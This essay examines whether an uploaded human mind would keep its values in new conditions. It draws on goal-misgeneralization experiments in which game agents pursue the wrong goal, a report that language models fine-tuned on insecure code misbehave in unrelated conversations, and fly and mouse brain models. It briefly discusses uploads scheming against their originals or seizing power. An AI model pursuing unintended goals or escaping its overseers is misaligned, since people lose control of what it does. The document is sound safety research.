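# Could an uploaded human mind keep its values and identity in a radically different environment?

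## What uploading is, and the argument that the new environment rules it out

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical process in which engineers would copy the workings of one person's brain into a computer program that would then think, remember and decide as that person does. The resulting program is called an upload, or emulation. Some people hope to outlive their bodies this way, and others see a way to build human-level machine intelligence without first understanding intelligence. Nobody has uploaded a human being. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which collects the views of six MIT researchers, describes the scale of the task as tens of billions of neurons with more than 100 trillion points of connection.

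The usual plan begins with scanning a preserved brain. A laboratory cuts the brain into extremely thin slices, images each one under an electron microscope and traces the neurons from slice to slice. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The connectome doesn't show what each neuron does with the signals it receives, so the next step is modelling the rule by which each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, an essay on whether anyone could upload a brain without understanding how it works, places this step between the brain map and the finished upload. Running the upload then means repeatedly computing every neuron's output from its inputs, and giving the simulated brain something to sense and something to move. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Moravec (1992) described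 a slower route, in which electronic parts gradually replace failing brain tissue until nothing biological remains.

How much detail the model needs is an open question. The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks whether the wiring alone fixes a person's intelligence, personality and experience, or whether the brain's chemistry matters too. More detail requires far more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap for the field, estimate about 10^18 operations per second for a model of spiking neurons and 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Sandberg's target, which Mandelbaum quotes, is "full functional equivalence", meaning that the upload replicates all the original's relevant behaviour, as well as its internal causal links.

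An upload that hit this target without error would be an exact copy, one that responds as the original would in every situation, familiar or not. The makers of a fitted copy adjust its parts or behaviour until they match recorded data, and they know it to match only near those data. Any upload that people build will presumably be a fitted copy to some degree. The exact copy is still worth considering because it has no engineering errors, so anything that goes wrong with it must come from the person or the new surroundings.

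### What "possible" covers

Asking whether uploading is possible can mean asking whether anyone can build a working upload, whether it would keep the person's values, or whether it would be the same person.

Mandelbaum asks whether copying a brain's wiring would reproduce the person's psychology and, if so, whether that would be enough to make the copy that person. He points out that uploading could succeed as a way of making artificial intelligence even if it preserved nobody's identity. Whether an upload would keep the person's values is a third question. In this dispute, a person's values are what they would choose, pursue and approve of across situations. An upload could start with all of those values and lose many of them over the following century.

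Which question matters most depends on what the upload is for. A person who hopes to survive death cares most about identity. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on a proposal to run AI safety researchers as fast uploads, suggests that an upload of human origin might plausibly come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. For safety research, it hardly matters whether the upload really is the researcher, as long as it keeps the researcher's values. Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate question, since a program might keep choosing as the person did whether or not it experienced anything.

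### Distribution shift

The argument that an uploaded mind would not keep its values borrows the idea of distribution shift from machine learning. Distribution shift occurs when the range of situations in which a system must act differs from the range that formed it or in which its makers tested it. A situation outside that earlier range is out of distribution.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot cannot tell which, because all three are compatible with its training. More practice without a vase would not help. Adding vases to the training would settle this case, but Plaut thinks it is impractical or impossible to cover every case in advance, since the world keeps changing.

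Suppose two rules for responding to situations, f and g, agree on every situation in P. No test drawn from P can tell them apart. If Q lies wholly outside P, the two rules may still disagree on every situation in Q, so the probability that f(x) differs from g(x) can be 0 when x comes from P and 1 when x comes from Q.

Some shifts are much milder than this. If the robot meets more espresso cups and fewer mugs than before, the proportions have changed, but its training still covers each situation. Much depends on whether an upload would face old situations in new proportions or new kinds of situations.

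Let f be a particular person's way of responding. A copy fitted to recorded data follows a different rule that agrees with f near that data, but elsewhere it may be unfaithful and do something the person would never have done. An exact copy follows f everywhere, so the worry is instead that f, applied in Q, may produce responses that have little to do with what the person cared about in P. The original human would have had the same trouble in the same conditions.

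### Four changes in one word

"The new environment" of an upload can mean four changes, and they need not come together.

Uploading always changes the hardware, from living tissue to processors. By definition, this change makes no difference to how an exact copy responds. It is less certain that a real upload could come close to an exact copy. Mandelbaum finds it reasonable to define a belief by its role in thought and action, but much more doubtful to define experiences and motivational states that way. His doubt applies directly to values, since they involve motivation.

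Uploading also changes the body and the senses, and the builders can choose by how much. Some philosophers hold that the body is part of what makes up the mind, so a brain in a vat would not think at all. Mandelbaum grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that it limits which environments an upload could run in, but not which hardware. The upload would need analogues of perception and movement and some objects to interact with, which anyone able to copy a whole brain could probably supply. Moravec also expected human uploads to have simulated bodies, which he thought they would need to stay sane. He estimated that a brain would fit in less than 10^15 bits, and that the body and its immediate surroundings might take a thousand times more.

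An upload's social position might change more than anything else. The wiki entry *Whole Brain Emulation* notes that an upload could run faster than a biological brain, copy itself and keep backups. Its speed and numbers could bring it great power. Moravec imagined hardware on which one second of outside time gives a year of thinking, a speed-up of about thirty million times. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that because software is so easy to copy exactly, population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. *Whole Brain Emulation* also raises the possibility that uploads with a certain outlook could make the most copies, so that their outlook comes to dominate society. That would change the population's outlook, but it could happen without any individual upload changing its mind.

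Finally, the mind's own design may change if the upload edits itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supposes that a true emulation could raise its own intelligence by modifying itself and then help protect humanity from dangerous AI. But if nobody understands how the upload works, it can't safely edit much. *8 examples* describes such an upload as an uninterpretable block of data that perfectly simulates a smart, nice adult, but mostly just breaks if someone changes random bits and tries to run it. Edits that leave it running are also risky, because each part of a brain developed alongside the other parts as they are, and enlarging or speeding up one part puts all its neighbours into new conditions. The upload might also fail to notice if each edit changed its goals a little.

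In the notation above, a new body or social position changes the situations x, self-editing changes the rule f, and new hardware changes f only to the extent that the copy is imperfect. An upload goes through very few of these changes if it lives at an ordinary pace in a good simulation of its home town, among friends, and leaves its own code alone. One that runs a million times faster than its relatives, in ten thousand copies, with a redesigned memory, goes through nearly all of them. An argument that the second upload couldn't keep its values and identity may not apply to the first.

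### What it would mean to keep one's values

A simple standard is that the person and the upload would make the same choice in the same situation. An exact copy meets this standard by definition on the day it starts running.

But people learn from what happens to them, so the rule f changes over time. A more demanding standard is that the upload must still have the same priorities after years in the new setting, and even an exact copy can fail to meet it. Suppose a woman who has always put her family before her work is uploaded and spends two hundred subjective years among colleagues who run at her speed, while her children seem to her to barely move. She may well come to put her work first. This would not be a copying error, because the biological woman would have changed in the same way if she could have lived through the same two centuries.

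Gradual change of this kind is called value drift, whether or not the person would have approved of it beforehand. Someone who slowly loses a prejudice ends up with different priorities, but may have hoped for that change. A third standard therefore permits endorsed change, meaning change that the earlier person would accept on informed reflection. The earlier person has to be the judge because almost any mind will approve of whatever values it currently has.

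This last standard seems to me-too easy to state and hard to apply.

The earlier person must judge a life that involves being copied and working for centuries, which is far from anything that person has dealt with. That judgement may be unreliable for the same reason that the values were in doubt.

### The argument

The argument from distribution shift appears to have no standard statement. In the nearest early version, Moravec imagined uploaded humans earning their living in a computer network beside artificial minds, where each had to pay for memory and computing time. A human there would be like someone plodding in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, because every piece of data would have to reach the human mind in the form of an object, an animal or a coin. The cheapest remedy would be to drop the simulated body, together with the parts of the mind that interpret its sensations.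 The person would then be tempted to replace inner mental processes with better ones bought from the AIs. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Moravec's upload loses its humanity through economic pressure and a series of choices, each sensible at the time. The claim that human values would misfire in the new setting came from later writers on AI, not from Moravec. In the late 2000s some of them argued that evolution had tested the human brain only in ancestral conditions, and that testing makes a system robust only over the range tested. From about 2018 AI safety researchers described the problem as distribution shift. They argued that if trained networks go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, human moral judgement might too, once technology gives people powers and choices that nobody had before. They mostly had living humans in mind, but the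 argument can also be applied to uploads.

1. A person's values are dispositions that formed in a limited range of conditions, P.
2. Uploading puts the mind in conditions, Q, that lie far outside P.
3. Nothing fixes how those dispositions behave in Q.
4. So one cannot expect the person's values to survive uploading, nor, with them, the person's identity.

Premise 3 claims that nothing in the history of a person's dispositions made their output in Q fit the rest of what the person cares about. The upload's program still fixes what it will do, just as the coffee robot's program fixes what it does to the vase. Suppose a man who has always shared things equally with others now exists in ten copies, and he has to decide whether they count as ten people, with ten shares, or as one. He will give one answer, but everything he did before is compatible with both, so his past fairness did not determine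 which.

The argument also removes only a reason for confidence that the values will survive, and doesn't show that they will be lost. Anyone who claims that the new environment rules uploading out needs a further premise, for instance that most of the ways a mind might respond in Q would be bad by the person's own standards. The clause about identity also assumes that being the same person depends on keeping one's values, which philosophers disagree about.

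There are three ways to resist this argument. The first is to deny premise 2 and say that the shift is avoidable. Some of the same discussions of AI safety proposed keeping an emulated person in a familiar and supportive virtual setting, with other people for company. The second is to deny premise 3 and say that human dispositions carry over well enough, perhaps because people can reason about a new case and check the result against their instincts. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth does not expect an emulated Wyeth to scheme against the original, even when running much faster, though an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might. The third is to accept that the values would change but deny that this is a loss, as people commonly do when they look back on their own youth. Moravec came close to this view, since he called the bodiless mind "wonderful" even though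 he no longer counted it as human.

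## Trained AI systems in new settings, and whether the comparison with uploads holds

The third premise is that nothing fixes how a person's dispositions behave in conditions very different from the old ones. Most of its support comes from machine learning, where researchers can train a system in one setting and then observe it in another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure most relevant here, in which a system keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

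### The coin at the end of the level

Their first experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent is a neural network that takes the pixels on the screen as input. It starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. Training makes whatever behaviour led to points more likely. A program generates many varied levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising moves, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

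Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward R that training was meant to instil, from the behavioural objective, which is a different reward R′ that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. In the training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same points, so the points did not show which of the two the designers wanted.

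Success rates can hide this failure. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports on an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested with coins in scattered positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and mostly collected coins that happened to be in its path.

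The failure was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, describes an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. That agent could handle coins anywhere, including places where none had appeared in training. So premise 3 can't mean that dispositions never carry over beyond the conditions that formed them.

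The original levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level. Human lives may be varied in the same partial way. Everyone a person has dealt with had one body, lived at about the same pace and could be in only one place at a time, so counting bodies has always given the same result as counting minds.

A change in the proportions of familiar objects can be enough to cause trouble. In another of these games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An uploaded person could keep a habit in much the same way, for instance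 by hoarding time long after it had stopped being scarce.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an agent could avoid such errors by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The results suggest that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never had the goal of reaching the coin, and the change in its surroundings didn't make it lose that goal. It would presumably also have trouble detecting that the coin had moved, whereas a person would certainly notice waking up as ten people. This weakens the comparison with uploads, because the argument from distribution shift concerns values that a person has, and only the designers valued the coin.

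### How far trained dispositions carry

CoinRun agents are small and their world is simple. In a 2025 essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations must be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers evidence from large language models. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods give an AI a messy set of strange drives. They say these drives happen to produce good behaviour in training but will produce disaster in a more powerful system.

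Carlsmith finds it plausible that trained AI systems have strange drives. But he points out that fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well, though not perfectly, to inputs at least somewhat outside the training range. He thinks anyone who learns from the failures should learn from these successes too. He also warns that this could change quickly.

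He objects that the general argument sometimes amounts to saying that too many functions fit the limited data. This is the earlier point about the rules f and g. Taken alone, it would lead us to expect every trained system to generalise badly, but many generalise well. We therefore can't infer much from the existence of such a g about how likely training is to produce it. That likelihood depends on which rules the learning process tends to find, which the derivation does not cover.

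Narrow training can also change a language model's behaviour in situations far from those it was trained on. In experiments from 2025, models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. One explanation is that the training pushed the models towards the sort of character who would write such code. If that is right, the disposition spread to behaviour that nobody had trained for, but in a recognisably human pattern.

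Imperfect generalisation need not be catastrophic. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in certain odd ones. The second AI may still be honest wherever it matters. He suggests that people already differ in this way. Bob and Sally may both care a great deal about honesty and agree in nearly all everyday cases, but disagree about some far-fetched ones. Someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation has some reason to doubt Bob more, because his concept of honesty is slightly different, but little reason to expect him to lie.

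How much error a value can tolerate depends on how it is used. A program with a slightly odd notion of cats can still sort photographs well enough. The error would matter much more if the program had to find the most cat-like image possible, because the search would tend to select images that the program misjudges. Carlsmith's intuition is that refusing to lie is like sorting, since an honest person rejects dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, while pursuing an ideal long-term outcome is like the search. He would like to see more rigorous arguments on the question.

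This also applies to uploads, but the four premises don't account for it because they group all of a person's values together. An upload whose honesty had shifted a little might still refuse to cheat in almost every case. An equally small shift in its idea of happiness would be far more worrying if the upload set out to remake the world according to that idea.

### The charge that the argument proves too much

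Some people who expect trained AI systems to fail in settings unlike their training data have been quite hopeful about uploads. One participant in a series of workshops on AI risk reported that everyone there wished uploads could come before artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). They trusted faithful uploads but worried that the brain research needed for uploading would first let someone build a brain-like AI without a human upbringing or human emotions.

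A critic raised this comparison in a forum exchange about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. As the critic remembered the usual view, early uploads would probably be a good thing if the copy was faithful, the person was benevolent and nobody misused the technology first. But nobody's benevolence has been tested by running the world at electronic speed. If values formed in one range of situations can't be trusted in another, that applies to the benevolent person's values too. If they can be trusted, the critic may fairly ask why an AI that has learned human moral judgement should be so much worse than an upload. The critic even thought a single upload would be a worse guide to human values than what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse.

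Carlsmith makes a related point about the claim that human value is fragile. The usual argument for this claim compares two measures of how good an outcome is, one right and one slightly wrong, which agree across ordinary outcomes. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the two measures disagree, so the best outcome by the wrong measure is likely to be nearly worthless by the right one. Carlsmith notes that the same argument implies ruinous divergence between two humans with slightly different psychologies, and even between one human now and the same human later. He does not think this refutes the argument, because AIs differ from humans much more than humans differ from each other, so the two cases may not be alike. But to the extent that the argument has worrying implications for humans, he thinks we should worry about humans too.

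An upload that has lived for a subjective century is one human at a later time. Anyone who uses the fragility of value to reject trained AI should therefore explain why a long-lived, powerful upload would be better.

One reply is to accept the consequence. In the GPT-3 exchange, the critic's main opponent would not have given even the most faithful upload of the most benevolent person the power to launch nuclear weapons without a second key-holder and further safeguards. On this view, humans with the power of advanced AI would do better than many of the worst possibilities but would sooner or later wreck things. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't also claim that uploading a good person solves the problem by itself.

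The other reply is that the main complaint about trained AI was always the difficulty of getting a machine to aim at human values, rather than distribution shift. A sufficiently detailed physical model of some humans would contain their values, just as their brains do, but that wouldn't make a machine pursue them. A system that learns to predict what people approve of will also predict the approval they give by mistake, and more data of the same kind only makes it more accurate about the wrong target. Others who think AI alignment is hard add that human aims would have to be translated for a machine. The machine may divide the world into different concepts from ours, and many human aims refer to the person who has them. For example, Alice wants good food in her own stomach, so a machine that served her would need the aim of getting good food into Alice's stomach. Nobody has a general theory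 of how to convert one kind of aim into the other.

Uploading a mind copies its values together with the concepts they are attached to, so no one has to point the upload to those values or translate them into different concepts. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that human values may be about as complex as the mind itself, so finding out exactly what they are more or less requires running the mind. If so, running the mind is a more natural approach than describing its values to a machine.

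Some of the same writers also argue that, among minds close to the human design, competence and human values tend to go together because the values help the mind to function. For example, someone who feels pain but doesn't mind it copes worse with life. If they are right, a small error in an upload would be more likely to produce a less capable mind than a capable one with alien aims, the reverse of what happened in CoinRun. The evidence for this seems thin, and even among humans, some charming and successful people care very little about others.

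### Why an exact copy is a different case

To say that the CoinRun agent failed, one has to know what its designers wanted. Its behaviour alone doesn't show it. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that asks whether a recorded path τ looks more like the work of a system pursuing some reward or of a device following an arbitrary rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

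Each sum runs over the possible rewards R or rules d, and η is the weight each has before anyone looks at the path. A system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two.

Both quantities were computed for policies that moved around a small grid. A policy that always reached the goal counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and so did one that reliably went to where the goal used to be. A policy that had memorised a single route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, scored only 0.0674. The test identifies purposeful behaviour very well, but the first two policies differ only in the intended reward, which comes from outside the system.

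For an exact copy, the thing to match is the original person. Let h(x) be the original's response to situation x, and c(x) the copy's. By definition c(x) = h(x) for every x. So for any range of situations Q, however strange,

Pr(c(x) ≠ h(x)) = 0 when x comes from Q.

An exact upload would at first respond as the original person would in every situation, so a new situation couldn't reveal an existing difference between them. The CoinRun agent matched its designers' wishes only in the levels it trained on, so its behavior in other levels could differ from what they wanted.

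People change with experience, so the comparison has to hold over time as well. Write s_t for the state of the mind at moment t, x_t for what happens to it then, and U for the rule by which experience changes the state:

s_(t+1) = U(s_t, x_t)

If the copy starts in the original's state, follows the same U and meets the same events, its state will match the original's after the first step, and therefore after every later step. If brains are partly random, the copy is as likely as the original to give each response, but the two may respond differently.

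The original in this derivation is a hypothetical person who lives through the copy's circumstances. The actual original stays at home, has different experiences, and may well diverge from the copy. The derivation also covers only situations that the original could have met. A living brain cannot receive a direct feed of someone else's memories, so there may be no fact about how the original would have responded to one. In that case, there is no original response for the copy to match. If the upload rewrites its own code, it no longer follows U, and the guarantee does not apply.

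Real uploads will be fitted copies. Let m be such an upload's response, and let v be the response that the person would approve of on informed reflection. Whenever m differs from v, either m differs from h or h differs from v. For situations drawn from Q it follows that

Pr(m ≠ v) ≤ Pr(m ≠ h) + Pr(h ≠ v).

The first term on the right is copying error. The comparison with trained AI holds quite closely for this term, because a fitted copy also has a target outside itself, the person. The second term is the person's own reaction to novelty, for which experiments on game-playing agents are only a loose analogy. An exact copy makes the first term zero in every setting but leaves the second unchanged.

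Separating the two terms mostly answers the charge of inconsistency. Someone can expect trained AI to fail and a faithful upload to do well if they think a decent person could endorse most of his or her own reactions to new situations. But they can't also hold, as some in these debates do, that humans don't naturally extend their values beyond familiar conditions. If they believe that, they should expect an exact copy to go wrong in the same way the original would.

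### Good conduct, and who decides how values extend

A faithful copy won't necessarily behave well. An exact copy of a cruel person would be cruel, and a copy of a kind person would be as kind as that person would have been with the same powers, which nobody knows. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth is confident that an emulation would stay loyal to its original even if it came to hold supreme power, and that if its successors turned against the original, the emulation would not have intended it. Wyeth accepts that one could break this loyalty, for example by running the upload 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, but thinks that any basically competent scheme would avoid such things. The exact-copy derivation still applies to the insane upload, because it implies only that the original would have gone insane too.

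The harder problem is that v, the response the person would approve of, may not be well defined in Q. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how this can happen. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials that forced a choice. This was an error if the designers wanted lines, but a success if they wanted yellow things. Some writers therefore dislike the term "misgeneralization", which suggests that a natural, correct way of generalising exists and that the system missed it.

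The man who must decide whether his ten copies count as ten people or as one faces the same kind of choice, and he has no designer to ask. If whatever he decides is right because he is the only authority on his own values, then his values could never fail to survive, even if he went mad, and the question would be empty. Another possible standard is what he would decide after informed reflection. But he might reach different answers depending on how long he reflects, in whose company, and whether he does so as one copy or as ten, and nothing in an exact copy of his brain determines which way is the proper one. In one forum discussion of this problem, a participant held that humans are the only valid source for extending their own values, but that a human taken in isolation doesn't settle how to extend them.

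The commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that people have no settled preferences about many things, and that there may be correct answers about how they should form them. An emulation might find the necessary philosophy impossible, or might not care to do it. If so, for many people there may be no emulation that can be a perfectly aligned successor. This argument depends on a contested view in metaethics, and an ordinary human in the same position would be no better off.

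People judge their own actions, which gives them an internal check that doesn't depend on settling philosophical questions. In principle this check can fail. The CoinRun agent had two learned parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how many points to expect from each position. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the position the critic rated highest. The two parts had worked together in training without visible conflict, but they had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

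An upload might similarly find that its actions differ from what it approves of, in situations where the person had never noticed a difference. Unlike the game agent, a person who sees this happening can stop and think. Introducing the new conditions one at a time would help. Carlsmith recommends that developers raise an AI's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, and then test it at that fixed level before they trust it with more. The same order would suit an upload. It could live for some months at an ordinary pace as a single copy, and compare notes with the original and with old friends, before anyone ran it faster or made ten copies of it.

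## Fly and mouse brain models outside the range they were fitted to

Nobody can yet measure copying error in a human upload, but neuroscientists have built working models of the whole fruit fly brain and parts of the mouse brain. They have tested some of these models on inputs that were not used to fit them.

### How a good fit can hide a large error

Suppose a neuron's true response to an input of strength x is

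h(x) = x/(1 + x).

In a simple example, a neuron's response grows almost in proportion to a weak input, then levels off below 1. A laboratory records the neuron only for inputs between 0 and 0.2 and fits the straight line m(x) = 0.9x to the recordings. Within that range the error stays below 0.014, which could pass for noise. At x = 2 the neuron's true response is 0.67, but the line gives 1.8, which is more than the neuron can produce with any input.

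A modeller who knows why the response levels off can predict it much more accurately. Perhaps the cell has a fixed number of receptors, and each molecule of the input can bind only to a free one. The response then has the form x/(K + x), where K is the input that fills half the receptors. If the modeller estimates K as 1.05 when the true value is 1, the prediction at x = 2 is 0.66, about 0.01 too low.

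Knowing the mechanism isn't always enough to predict responses outside the fitted range. Suppose the laboratory doesn't know the maximum response either, and has to fit A·x/(K + x). The values A = 2 and K = 2.15 match the true response to within 0.004 between 0 and 0.2, closer than the straight line did, but they give 0.96 at x = 2. Responses to weak inputs contain very little information about the maximum, so the laboratory would have to test the neuron with strong inputs to find it.

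Large brain models have the same problem, with many more unknowns. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) discusses it in connection with the Blue Brain Project, which simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. Different settings of such a model can produce similar overall activity, so matching some recordings doesn't confirm that the model has the biology right or that it will predict anything new.

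### The fruit fly

The best test so far of a whole-brain model uses FlyWire, a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of about 127,400 neurons built from this diagram. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, and separate predictions determine whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others.

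The model had one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, which was the same everywhere in the brain. The researchers set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 controls. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92, or 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, and 84% of the time excluding this screen.

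With no further adjustment, the model also identified the main neurons of a circuit, separate from the sugar response, that makes the fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to one of these neurons, by 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that the first group would activate it strongly and that the second would not, and imaging in live flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that certain taste neurons, which other researchers had linked to an attraction to low salt, would stop a fly from extending its mouthpart towards weak sugar but not towards strong sugar.

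The parameter fitted to sugar responses could work beyond them because the model's responses depended mostly on its wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 under the true wiring.

The model's neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In a living brain, many neurons are active all the time, and a cell can set off a movement by inhibiting another cell that was holding the movement back. The researchers suspect this explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, which appears to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When the researchers raised the simulated stimulation from 50 to 200 firings a second, the screen produced five more false alarms.

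These omissions matter more for values than for reflexes. In a live fly, hunger changes how sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for water-sensing neurons. The model has no such internal states, so it can predict what follows from a strong sugar signal but not how much a fly wants sugar.

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, has joined the fly model to a virtual body. Lifelike movement in that body would be weaker evidence for the brain model than it looks. The FlyWire diagram leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that drive the legs, and includes only parts of the neurons that run from the brain to the cord, so the simulation must get its leg control from somewhere else. An artificial network can supply it without any fly wiring, as Vaxenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 when they trained one to make a simulated fly walk and fly along the paths of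 real flies. A better test would be to silence particular neurons in the simulation and see whether the virtual fly fails in the same way as a living fly with those neurons silenced.

### The mouse

Nobody has a wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, instead fitted a deep neural network to 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. The network predicts each neuron's activity from the film and the animal's pupil position and running speed.

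The researchers tested the network on visual stimuli that were not in its training data and compared its predictions with held-back recordings. The simulated neurons also responded most strongly to the same angles and positions in the visual field as the real ones. So a model can be useful on new stimuli even if its builders never looked at how the neurons connect.

But the shift was probably mild. Natural films contain edges at every angle and movement in every direction, so a test pattern of moving stripes is a new image made of familiar elements. The animal is also still a mouse watching a screen. Good results on this test don't show how well the network would perform if the mouse were starving or had to learn that one of the patterns meant danger.

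A central part of the network was shared among eight mice. For a new mouse, the researchers kept this part fixed and retrained only the parts that linked it to that animal, which gave better predictions than training a whole network on that mouse alone. Human uploads might benefit from the same method, since nobody will ever have enough data on one person. But wherever data on the person ran out, the shared part would fill the gap with what people in general do. The upload might then cope sensibly with its new life but lose whatever was unusual about the person's values, and nobody would see anything odd in its behaviour.

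Billeh and colleagues (2020) built a more mechanistic model of mouse visual cortex, simulating a column of about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They tuned the connections until the firing matched recordings, and the model reproduced many of the responses of real neurons to moving stripes. In 2023 another team found that the electrical currents in the model did not match those in real cortex. The team had to adjust the connection strengths and add feedback from elsewhere in the brain before the fit improved. Some of the original model's settings were therefore wrong, even though it had the right kind of parts and passed the tests its makers chose.

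### Why a model of mechanism tends to carry further

A situation can be new to a person without pushing the person's neurons outside their usual range. Someone who wakes up as one of ten copies has never had to divide an inheritance among the copies, but the neurons that work on the problem still receive signals from other neurons, mostly at rates that have occurred thousands of times before. If a model reproduces each neuron's behavior accurately over its usual range and connects the neurons correctly, it may respond as the person would to a situation that is new to both.

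A model of behaviour has to predict new answers directly from earlier ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably generate a false one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

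The two approaches can overlap. Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the behaviour of 459 pairs of courting flies. They had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males, and they switched off the corresponding unit when training the network on those flies. They used no neural recordings in training, but the units' activity had a 35% correlation with that of the real neurons. We can therefore learn something about mechanism from behaviour, especially when the experimenter interferes with the mechanism, but a 35% correlation leaves much undetermined.

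A mechanistic model loses its advantage if new conditions push the neurons themselves outside their usual range, just as the straight line in the worked example became a problem only when the input reached 2. This might happen constantly in an upload that never slept, lacked a hormone its neurons had always been bathed in, or received signals from an artificial sense.

Errors can also build up, since one neuron's output is another's input. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but did poorly over longer periods. The networks received no data on what the worms were sensing, so this result probably overstates how quickly a good emulation would become inaccurate. Real brains have mechanisms that damp disturbances. If an emulation includes these mechanisms, small errors may die out, but a modeller who doesn't know about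 them may well leave them out.

### An upload also needs the right rules of learning

A person in a new environment has to learn, and learning changes the brain. An upload therefore needs both the correct initial state and, in the earlier notation, the rule U by which experience changes that state. A wiring diagram records only the state. If engineers scanned a brain perfectly but kept every connection fixed, the upload could never learn the layout of its new home or remember a conversation from the day before.

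A slightly wrong rule for how connections change could do more harm than no rule, and it would be harder to notice. Suppose a connection in the real brain strengthens on some days and weakens on others but stays the same on average, while in the model it grows 0.1% stronger every day. After a week it is only 0.7% too strong, which tests would probably miss. After ten years it is about 38 times too strong. Real brains have processes that keep connections within bounds, so a faithful copy should not drift this far, but those processes are part of the rule and could also be modeled wrongly.

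Steven Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, gives reasons to think that the rules will be hard to get right. For example, animals that eat a new food develop an aversion to it if they feel sick a few hours later, but not if they feel sick within minutes or after several days. The cause seems to be two molecular changes in certain neurons, which begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of their measurements.

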